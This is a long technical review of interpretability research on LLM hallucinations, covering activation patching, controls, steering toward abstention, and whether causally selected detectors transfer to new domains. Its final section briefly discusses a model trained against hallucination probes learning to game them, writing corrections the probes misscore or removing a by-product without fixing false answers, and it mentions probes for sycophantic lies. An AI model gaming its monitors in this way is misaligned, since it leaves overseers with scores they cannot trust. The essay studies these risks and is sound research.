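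Patching can also point to different components depending on whether it restores an answer in a failed run or breaks it in a correct run. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the token "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". If the failed run has random words instead, restoring the neuron's activation brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output alone does not. Corrupting either one in the correct run breaks the prediction. Restoring a correct answer by patching a late component therefore does not show that the error began there, because that component may contain only the result of earlier computation.

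Some experimenters create the failed run by adding random noise to the prompt's input vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against relying on this. They cite *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which found that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than the original method used.

### What each control rules out

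| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same edit to random components in the same layers | Any edit to these layers would do the same | The selected components may matter for every task |
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size would do the same | Later layers may ignore most random directions |
| Positive control | The code or the measure can't register an effect | Whether the tested feature has one naturally |
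| Capability check | The edit damages the model in general | Narrow damage and dormant pathways |
| Judgement of the changed answers | The "corrections" are new errors, hedges or nonsense | How the edit produced them |

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) illustrates the first control. Llama-3-8B had to recognise letter sequences such as "X H X H" after seeing ten examples. Replacing the outputs of the 1% of heads that best match repeated text with their averages lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer, lowered it to 85.9%.

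They then left the selected heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar text earlier. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the loss came from blocking this one operation, which the comparison with random heads could not have shown.

Editing a selected feature has to have a larger effect than editing a random one, because otherwise there is no reason to think the selection found anything special. But a larger effect is not enough to show that the feature causes errors. If the other heads in the same layer of the invented model have average outputs near zero, zeroing any of them changes nothing. Zeroing the selected head then has a larger effect than zeroing any random head, even though the variation that predicts errors has no effect.

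Random directions can be an even weaker control. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any particular direction. If later layers respond strongly to only one direction, a random push has about 1/64 of the effect of an equally long push along that direction. A stronger control is a difference of means for an unrelated property, such as the question's topic or length. Marks and Tegmark used a control of this kind, a direction built from likely and unlikely text, and it nearly matched a truth direction in one test.

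A capability check would reveal the problem with the invented head, because zeroing it also removes all 50 correct answers. The check should include questions similar to those under study, since a model can lose the ability to recall names and still do arithmetic perfectly.

Someone also has to read the changed answers, because if an edit changes 30 of 100 false answers, the new ones could be 30 correct answers, 30 abstentions or 30 different wrong names. Vicentino discovered through such a check that ablating 200 entity latents had made a model wrong more often. The judge, whether a person or a model, should not know which answers came from the edited model.

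Checks for side effects need positive controls, which are cases where the check should find a side effect. Liu and Chen built a check that holds later neurons within the range they have on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended on neurons outside that range. For edits along directions trained to avoid the main signal in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on one grammar task.

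On the planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. The reassuring result for standard edits therefore provides almost no evidence about unnatural combinations.

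## Why causing an error is easier than correcting one

An edit can pass all of these checks and act on a real cause of hallucination without correcting any answers. To name the director of *12 Angry Men*, a model must have stored the fact, recall it for this question, and give that name rather than another. Breaking any of these steps can cause an error, but repairing one corrects the answer only if the other two worked.

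If each of the three steps succeeds on 90% of questions, independently of the others, the model answers 73% of questions correctly (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 27% incorrectly. Breaking recall completely would make every correct answer wrong, but repairing it completely would fix only the errors where recall alone had failed. Those make up 8% of questions (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 30% of the errors.

Heimersheim and Nanda note the same imbalance in patching. Copying correct states into a failed run typically has small effects, while copying corrupted states into a correct run typically has large ones. The imbalance reverses when either of two heads can supply the answer on its own.

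Real errors do seem to begin at different steps. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, examined facts that three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters got wrong. They counted the right answer as retrieved if the MLPs at any layer ranked it in the top 1% of the vocabulary at the last token of the subject's name. By this test, the models had retrieved the answer in 78% of Llama-2's errors, 70% of Pythia's and 33% of GPT-J's, so in those cases they went wrong later. The test is generous because the top 1% is 320 tokens in Llama-2, so some of these answers may have been only loosely associated with the subject.

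### How the measure decides the verdict

If a model never learned a fact, the best an edit can achieve is an abstention. Suppose a familiarity signal makes a model answer questions it should decline, and an edit removes the signal. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| Before the edit | Correct after | Wrong after | Abstains after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (40) | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong (50) | 0 | 20 | 30 |
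| Abstains (10) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 20 | 45 |

Whether the edit looks like a success depends on the measure:

| Measure | Before | After | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers corrected | – | 0% | No effect |
| Accuracy on all questions | 40% | 35% | Harmful |
| Number of false answers | 50 | 20 | Large success |
| Accuracy when the model answers | 44% | 64% | Success |
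| Truthful share, counting abstentions | 50% | 80% | Large success |
| Truthful share × informative share | 0.45 | 0.44 | No effect |

To test whether the signal causes false answers, the relevant measure is the number of false answers, which fell by 60%. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy et al., 2026) uses the correction rate, which would be the right measure to test whether the signal blocks recall. Whether the hypothetical edit is worth using is a separate question. It prevents 30 false answers and loses 5 correct ones, so it is worth using if a false answer does more than a sixth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

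Counting only abstentions has the opposite weakness. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) built steering directions from pairs of prompts that differed only in the part that should make a model abstain, such as a fictional novel in place of a real one. In Qwen3-4B, adding these directions at some middle layers raised abstention on ambiguous questions and questions about fictional entities, but also on questions the model should have answered. Random directions had no effect, which is good evidence that the steering directions control abstention. However, the study did not score whether the remaining answers were correct. This matters little for a fictional novel, since any author the model names is wrong, but a lot for answerable questions.

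*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) gives an extreme example from a social bias test, in which steering improved the bias score because the model chose "unknown" more often, even when the context supplied the answer. In the religion category, steering switched 83.2% of answerable items to "unknown", and accuracy on those items fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers models that answer questions about images, includes a version that adjusts the steering strength for each input to avoid such general refusal.

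A model can also make fewer false statements by writing less. In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026), stronger steering with one method reduced hallucinations in image descriptions but also shortened the descriptions, because the model became more likely to stop early. Gao and colleagues measured over-compliance, which also can't substitute for counting false answers.

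Net accuracy can hide real effects. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering corrected the model's answers to some of 512 test problems and made others wrong, with no consistent net gain. It also changed the output's length, so the directions did affect the computation. Reporting every transition, as in the first table above, would show such effects.

### The same prompt with true and false continuations

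Akarlar's *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* makes the most direct comparison of causing and correcting errors. Akarlar gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 61 prompts and sampled 20 continuations of each. For 27 prompts, the model wrote at least two correct and two hallucinated continuations. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly with Naypyidaw 3 times and with a wrong answer, such as Yangon, 17 times.

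Because this design compares runs of the same prompt, the model's internal state at the end of the prompt is identical in every run. The runs diverge only when random sampling picks different first tokens. A detector that reads that state therefore can't predict which continuation will follow. At best, it can predict how often the prompt leads to errors. A probe did this fairly well across all 61 prompts (correlation 0.78), but mostly by distinguishing types of prompt. Among the 22 prompts about invented people, places and theories, the correlation was −0.05.

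Akarlar then patched the residual stream just after the first generated token, one layer at a time, in both directions. Each layer had 24 trials from eight prompts.

| Patch | Outcome counted | Best layer | Average of 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated state into a correct run | Hallucinated | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Correct state into a hallucinated run | Correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |
| Correct state from another prompt into a hallucinated run | Correct | 12.5% | – |
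| State from another hallucinated run into a hallucinated run | Correct | 12.5% | – |
| No patch, prompt sampled again | Correct | 10.4% | – |

Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a stable state that is easy for the model to enter and hard to leave. But all three controls measure how often the model ends up correct, so they apply only to attempts to correct an error. No control copies an unrelated state into a correct run to measure how often an arbitrary disturbance produces an error.

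That control matters because errors were more common than correct answers even without patching. By the published counts, 55% of the original samples from the 27 prompts were hallucinations and 32% were correct. On the eight prompts used for patching, the model was correct only 10.4% of the time when sampled again. If a patch only disrupted the run and the model then continued by chance, many more correct runs would turn wrong than wrong runs would turn correct. The average corruption rate of 68.5% may therefore not be far above what chance would produce.

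The measurements are also noisy. Akarlar tested the same patch, at layer 20 just after the first token, in several parts of the study. The corruption rate was 87.5% in one and 58.3% in another, while the correction rate ranged from 12.5% to 33.3%. Patching four steps in a row corrected 33.3% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 12.5% for one step in the same test. Akarlar takes this as a sign that correction needs sustained intervention, but the increase is no larger than the variation between repeated tests of the single patch.

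Timing may explain some of the difficulty. The patch leaves the first token in place, so a model that has started writing "Yangon" has to abandon the word to reach "Naypyidaw". Correction succeeded most often just after the first token, at 29.2%, and fell to 12.5% two steps later. Causing an error is plausibly easier than correcting one, but this experiment in one small model doesn't establish how much easier, or that a stable state explains the difference.

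### Recovering facts after fine-tuning

Correction should be easier when a model has stored the facts but something interferes with recall. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can cause this interference. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that a model hallucinated more as it learned new facts during fine-tuning.

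*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) showed that accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by about 15 points when the fine-tuning data included unfamiliar facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the data included only familiar facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. Unfamiliar facts about invented names lowered accuracy, while a million facts about random identifiers had almost no effect, which suggests that new facts interfere with similar old ones rather than using up the model's storage.

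Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) tried to reverse the damage in *MoRFI* by steering single SAE latents. They fine-tuned three models on question sets in which the share of unfamiliar facts ranged from 0% to 100%, then looked for latents whose activity rose or fell steadily with that share. They steered each candidate in the versions trained only on unfamiliar facts and tuned the steering strength of the best ones. The table shows accuracy on the questions they used to tune that strength.

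| Model | Trained on unfamiliar facts | Same model, best latent steered | Trained on familiar facts | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% | 38% |

The gains largely held up on new questions. Averaged over twelve latents, steering raised accuracy by 21.2% of its starting value, compared with 23.0% on the tuning questions. The gains also depended on the choice of latents. Dimakopoulos and colleagues steered other latents whose activity differed greatly between the two extreme models but did not change steadily in between, and only 11% to 33% of those improved accuracy at all, depending on the model.

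Between 72% and 87% of the newly correct answers were to questions that the comparison model, trained only on familiar facts, also answered correctly. (A caption in the paper describes these percentages as the share of lost accuracy that steering restored, but the table above shows that steering restored much less.) We would expect this overlap if steering restored access to stored facts.

However, better guessing could also produce a high overlap. For one Llama latent, more than half of the newly correct answers were countries of origin that the comparison model also knew. Llama already knew most facts of this kind before fine-tuning, and there are few plausible countries. Comparing the overlap within each type of question would help separate recall from guessing.

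Still, steering along a single direction could correct errors on many different questions if the model has stored the names and the same obstacle keeps it from recalling them. The direction would only need to remove that obstacle, so these results answer the objection that one direction can't supply a different name for every question.

It is less clear that the latents are that obstacle. The edits were 1.9 to 4.1 times as large as the full average shift that fine-tuning had produced at that layer. In Llama, the most effective latent had become less active as the share of unfamiliar facts rose, and reducing it further gave the best results, so that edit can't have worked by restoring the latent's old value. The experiment shows what Che and Li call control, but Dimakopoulos and colleagues accept that they have not established the mechanism of forgetting.

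### Which errors an edit could correct

Other evidence supports the idea that steering corrects errors mainly when the model knows the answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a set of trivia questions, repeating each question six times. They treated a fact as unknown if all six answers were wrong and as known if all six were right. For the known facts, they then changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate, and collected the cases where the model now answered wrongly. Steering 48 attention heads corrected 13% to 21% of these errors, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown facts.

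The gap was consistent across models and prompts, but Simhi and colleagues built a separate direction for each group of errors, so the two groups did not receive the same edit. Errors on known facts may also have been easier to correct because a small change to the prompt had caused them, so a small edit might be enough to undo them. The few corrections on unknown facts could be lucky guesses, or the model may have known those facts but failed to produce them in six attempts.

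How many errors can be corrected depends on how we define knowing a fact. Llama-3.1-8B failed all six attempts on 7,356 questions, about nine times as many as it knew but got wrong under the more realistic changed prompts. This suggests most of its errors could not be corrected. But Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that larger commercial models store far more facts than they can readily recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete 95% to 98% of tested facts when given the preceding Wikipedia passage, yet failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts without step-by-step reasoning.

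The definitions make this gap look larger. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it usually answered all four versions of the question correctly. Even so, when the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

An internal edit could therefore do different things for different errors:

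| Why the answer is wrong | Best result to expect from an edit |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Abstention |
| The question is about something that does not exist | Abstention, which is also the right response |
| The model stored the fact but did not recall it for this question | A correct answer, if the edit restores recall |
| The model recalled the fact but ranked another answer higher | A correct answer, if the edit changes the ranking |
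| Random sampling picked a wrong first token | A correct answer, if the edit acts before that token |

Before editing anything, researchers can sort errors by whether the model can produce the right answer when they reword the question, sample several answers or let it reason first. If the right answer appears, a correction rate of zero is informative. If it never appears, they should count how many false answers the edit turns into abstentions and how many correct answers it loses.

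## Whether causally tested signals work better in new settings

Many developers want to use an internal signal only to flag likely errors, not to correct them, and they need a detector that still works on questions unlike the ones used to build it. Few experiments have tested the natural expectation that signals that cause errors will work better on new questions than signals that only accompany them, and there seem to be none on hallucination features.

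### The argument for better transfer

Suppose two probes predict equally well when a model will name the wrong director of a film, but one measures a cause of the errors and the other only detects films from the 1930s. On questions about songs from the 1990s, the second probe would give every question about the same score, so its AUROC would be about 0.5. The first should still predict errors if the model handles songs and films in the same way.

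Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, set out the general argument. Let Y be whether the answer is wrong and X the signals that directly cause errors. If the process that produces errors is the same in the old setting P and the new setting Q, then

E_P[Y | X] = E_Q[Y | X]

The signals may be active more or less often in the new setting, but each combination of their values still has the same risk of error.

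This holds for the complete set of direct causes, but not necessarily for a single feature that accounts for a fifth of a behaviour, which is about the most Che and Li measured for one entity latent. The equation also implies only stability, not accuracy. Kostin and colleagues note that methods restricted to stable features often do worse on realistic tests than ordinary training. Researchers usually can't tell from the available data which features are stable, and the stable ones may predict weakly.

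### When a cause transfers badly and a by-product transfers well

Errors may have different causes in different domains, so a signal that causes errors may detect them well in one domain and poorly in another. Suppose such a signal is active on every error that comes from failed recall and on 10% of all other answers, right or wrong. If 80% of the errors in film trivia come from failed recall, the signal detects 82% of the errors and has an AUROC of 0.86. If only 20% of the errors about legal documents come from failed recall, it detects 28% of them and its AUROC falls to 0.59, even though it is still a cause of errors.

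A feature can also affect a model's answers in the same way in two settings but predict errors in only one, because whether an answer is false depends on the world as well as on the model. Suppose a model guesses people's nationality from their surnames. The feature behind this guess will produce wrong answers about people whose families emigrated and correct answers about those whose families stayed. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) argues that shortcuts like this, learned from the training text, lead to errors so confident and consistent that standard detectors miss them, even in larger models.

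Some internal states that affect a model's answers predict errors poorly in any setting. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found states in early layers that strongly affected a model's answers but only weakly predicted whether those answers were right, probably because the model computes these states correctly even when it makes a mistake later.

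By-products can be both stable and accurate. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer in a new group of patients with a different skin tone. One symptom looks different in the new group, but another may look the same. Adding the unchanged symptom to the known causes could improve the prediction, even though symptoms do not cause the disease.

A hallucination detector can work in the same way. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of observer models, which read text that another model has already written. An observer's states can't have caused the errors in that text. A single probe still reached an AUROC between 0.858 and 0.934 on document-based answers from six different models. Leaving one of the six out of training, along with the documents used to test it, lowered the AUROC by an average of only 0.003. This test changed the model that wrote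 the answers but not the kind of task, so the probe might still fail on other kinds.

### Transfer across subjects and tasks

*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) treats transfer as a separate problem, where a detector trained on one domain has to work on several others. Vaddi and Vaddi tested transfer for hallucination-associated neurons by training a separate classifier on each of six subject areas and testing it on all six. In five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.783 within an area and 0.563 across areas. The table shows the averages over the five models.

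| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

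The code classifiers were weak even on code, but leaving code out makes little difference. The other five areas average 0.82 within an area and 0.59 across areas.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. But several of their tasks measure error in general, not the invention of facts. In the financial task, the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, and in the moral task, it judges right and wrong, so it can fail at either without making anything up.

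The tasks also differ in format. Transfer was best between law and science, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to shared structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both tasks are multiple-choice tests.

Format may also explain why some classifiers did worse than guessing. The lowest score was 0.210, for a classifier trained on code and tested on moral questions in Nemotron-4B. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that neurons that predict errors in one domain can predict correct answers in another. But both tasks have only two possible answers, so the classifier may just have recognised which answer the model gave. If most errors on code were wrong "yes" answers and most errors on moral questions were wrong "no" answers, such a classifier would rank the moral answers backwards. The score is also the most extreme of 150 transfers, and some test sets had as few as 26 examples.

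Poor transfer could mean either that the mechanisms behind hallucination differ between domains or that the classifiers had learned correlates of hallucination rather than its causes. The second explanation fits well with Vaddi and Vaddi's other finding, that scaling these neurons barely changed the error rate.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that task type clearly correlates with hallucination in RAGTruth, the dataset on which ReDeEP had outperformed other detectors. One of its three tasks is to turn structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of these answers, compared with 52% in question answering and 46% in summaries. A rule that flags all and only the data-to-text answers has an AUROC of 0.712, close to ReDeEP's 0.733. On the data-to-text answers alone,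 ReDeEP scored 0.395, which is worse than guessing. Vankadaru and colleagues' medical probes may have similarly benefited from differences between datasets.

ReDeEP reads copying heads, which have some causal evidence behind them. Dubanowska and colleagues tested it on a second dataset, Dolly, using Llama-3-8B. It scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth, so basing the detector on components that the model uses did not make it transfer. This is a weak test of whether causal evidence helps detectors transfer, though, because ReDeEP's context score may measure the answer more than the heads' contribution. Ordinary linear probes did no better, scoring 0.51 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, after training on RAGTruth.

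Transfer can be much better between similar tasks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical claims. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. When the training data covered all five kinds and sycophantic lies, a single probe worked on all six. So a shared direction exists, although training on one kind of statement did not find it.

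Ying and colleagues then steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured

log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer of the same type)

Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, changing the ratio between the two probabilities by about 5% and 7%. The direction that detected falsehood most widely was therefore less useful for steering. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did worse because it also carries information about sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions.

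### Interventions inside the detector

Some papers describe a detector as causal even though nobody has intervened on the language model. *HalluSAE* calls its final stage causal detection, but that stage trains an ordinary probe on the latents with the largest calculated contributions to the output.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, do use interventions, but they make them inside the detector. Their method represents a text as a network of tokens linked by the language model's attention weights. For the link between tokens i and j, it calculates

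S_ij = |A_ij × ∂L/∂A_ij|

where A_ij is the attention weight and L is the detector's own loss. A small network then uses S to strengthen some links and weaken others before the detector classifies the text.

The score S estimates how much a link matters to the detector, not to the language model, which runs unedited. A link that had no effect on the model's answer could still score highly if it helped the classifier. The loss also depends on a label for whether the text is a hallucination. This label isn't available for new answers, and the description of the method doesn't specify what replaces it.

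Kong and colleagues' main reported gain comes from training and testing on the same dataset, TruthfulQA. They report it as 3.3% in the preprint but 5.2% in the abstract of the version published in the ACL Findings. The gain over HaluGNN, an earlier detector that uses the attention links as they are, also depends heavily on the model. AUROC rose from 0.839 to 0.868 in Qwen2-7B but only from 0.8803 to 0.8805 in Llama-2-7B.

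A separate experiment measured transfer by training the detector on one of four datasets and testing it on the other three. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 3.6% higher than HaluGNN's. This suggests that filtering the links helps a detector on new datasets, although all four are similar in style. The experimenters never tested what causes the model's errors, so the result isn't evidence that detectors work better when they use the causes of hallucination.

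### The closest direct comparison

No published experiment seems to select one set of hallucination features by intervention and another by prediction, then compare the two in new domains. Huang and colleagues come closest. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks, including factual questions, multiple-choice exams and judging whether a price falls within a range.

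They first looked for where the model stores a quantity it needs for each task, by training a search for the part of the state that changes the answer as the correct algorithm predicts when copied from one prompt into another. They then trained linear probes on that state, on the state at the last token of the prompt, and on states that carry only background information. They also altered the prompts in ten ways that left the task unchanged, such as adding typos, changing the language or rephrasing the instructions. The averages below are calculated from the published AUROCs.

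| Signal | Familiar prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the state with a causal role | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe on background states | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Output confidence | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The results on factual questions fit the causal argument best. On familiar prompts, the causal and last-token probes tied at 0.895, so testing on those prompts alone would give no reason to prefer either. The causal probe did better when the language changed (0.910 versus 0.808) and when the examples in the prompt changed (0.917 versus 0.858).

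Neither probe had an advantage on the exams or on an instruction-following task, before or after the changes. This is probably because the state with a causal role was at or near the last token anyway.

Another method did even better, with the best results on eight of the ten altered sets. It intervened on the model during detection by copying the relevant state from a new prompt into several prompts that the model had answered correctly, then checking whether the answers changed as expected. If they did not, the model had probably failed to compute what a correct answer requires.

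These results are encouraging, but the changes in setting were much smaller than a move from trivia to law. The search also requires a researcher to know roughly how the model solves the task, and nobody knows this for hallucination in general. Probes are also placed on the last token by convention, and another position might predict better. A fairer test for hallucination would select features from the same pool in two ways, first by their effect on false answers and then by how accurately they predict them, and compare the two resulting detectors on topics not used in either selection.

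### What causal evidence adds for each purpose

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper, argues that how much a developer needs to know about a feature depends on its use, and that classification requires the least. A linear probe can work on a representation that mixes several concepts, as long as a straight boundary still separates the classes. Steering requires isolating the group of dimensions that represents the concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating individual elements.

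Causal evidence adds little for flagging wrong answers if the developer can test the detector on labelled answers from the new setting. With 50 wrong and 50 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about ±0.10. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 0.78 to 0.56, but not to choose between detectors scoring 0.78 and 0.75. Causal evidence is more useful when the developer has no labelled answers from the new setting, or when the questions will keep changing, because it could help them choose between detectors that do equally well on familiar data.

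The position paper gives causal evidence more weight than this. Nanda and colleagues defend the pragmatic view that researchers should judge a method by its success on well-chosen test tasks. The position paper replies that such success supports a wider conclusion only if the test rules out features that would pass it but fail elsewhere. This objection is fair, but it also applies to interventions, since an effect measured on one set of prompts may not carry over to others. The position paper itself cites model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

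Intervention evidence is very useful to developers who want to reduce errors by editing a feature, because features that detect errors well have often turned out to be poor targets for edits. Evidence that editing the feature controls the model's output is enough for this purpose, as long as it comes from the setting where the developer will use the model. A system that only withholds or rechecks flagged answers doesn't need this evidence, because it doesn't edit the features.

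Explaining errors requires interventions. A detector that works in every domain may be detecting a by-product of the error, as the observer probes do. A detector that fails outside its own domain may have learned only a correlate of the error in that domain, so its failure doesn't show that each domain has its own mechanism. To support an explanation, experiments must test whether a feature is sufficient to cause errors and whether the model uses it, at values the feature naturally takes. These tests must be repeated in each domain the explanation is supposed to cover.

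Training a model to lower a detector's score is a harder case, because training changes the model that the detector measures. If the detector measures a by-product of hallucination, training can remove the by-product without correcting the false answers. If it measures a cause, lowering the score should also change the answers. Causal evidence helps for this reason, but it is not a guarantee, because training could create another route to the same errors.

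Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, avoid part of this problem. They trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct claims that a probe had flagged, and rewarded it using other probes that scored the corrections. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not earn a higher reward just by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write corrections that the probes score incorrectly.

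The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims, 35 from placing corrections in the text while the model was still writing, and 13 from the corrections fixing the flagged claims. Most of the improvement therefore depended on running the detector alongside the model.

Prasad and colleagues needed their probes' scores to keep matching the facts as training changed what the model wrote. They did not need to show that the features the probes read cause hallucinations. The most direct way to check whether the scores still match the facts is to compare them with newly fact-checked claims throughout training, since an intervention on the original model can't show how the probes will score text the model has not yet learned to write.
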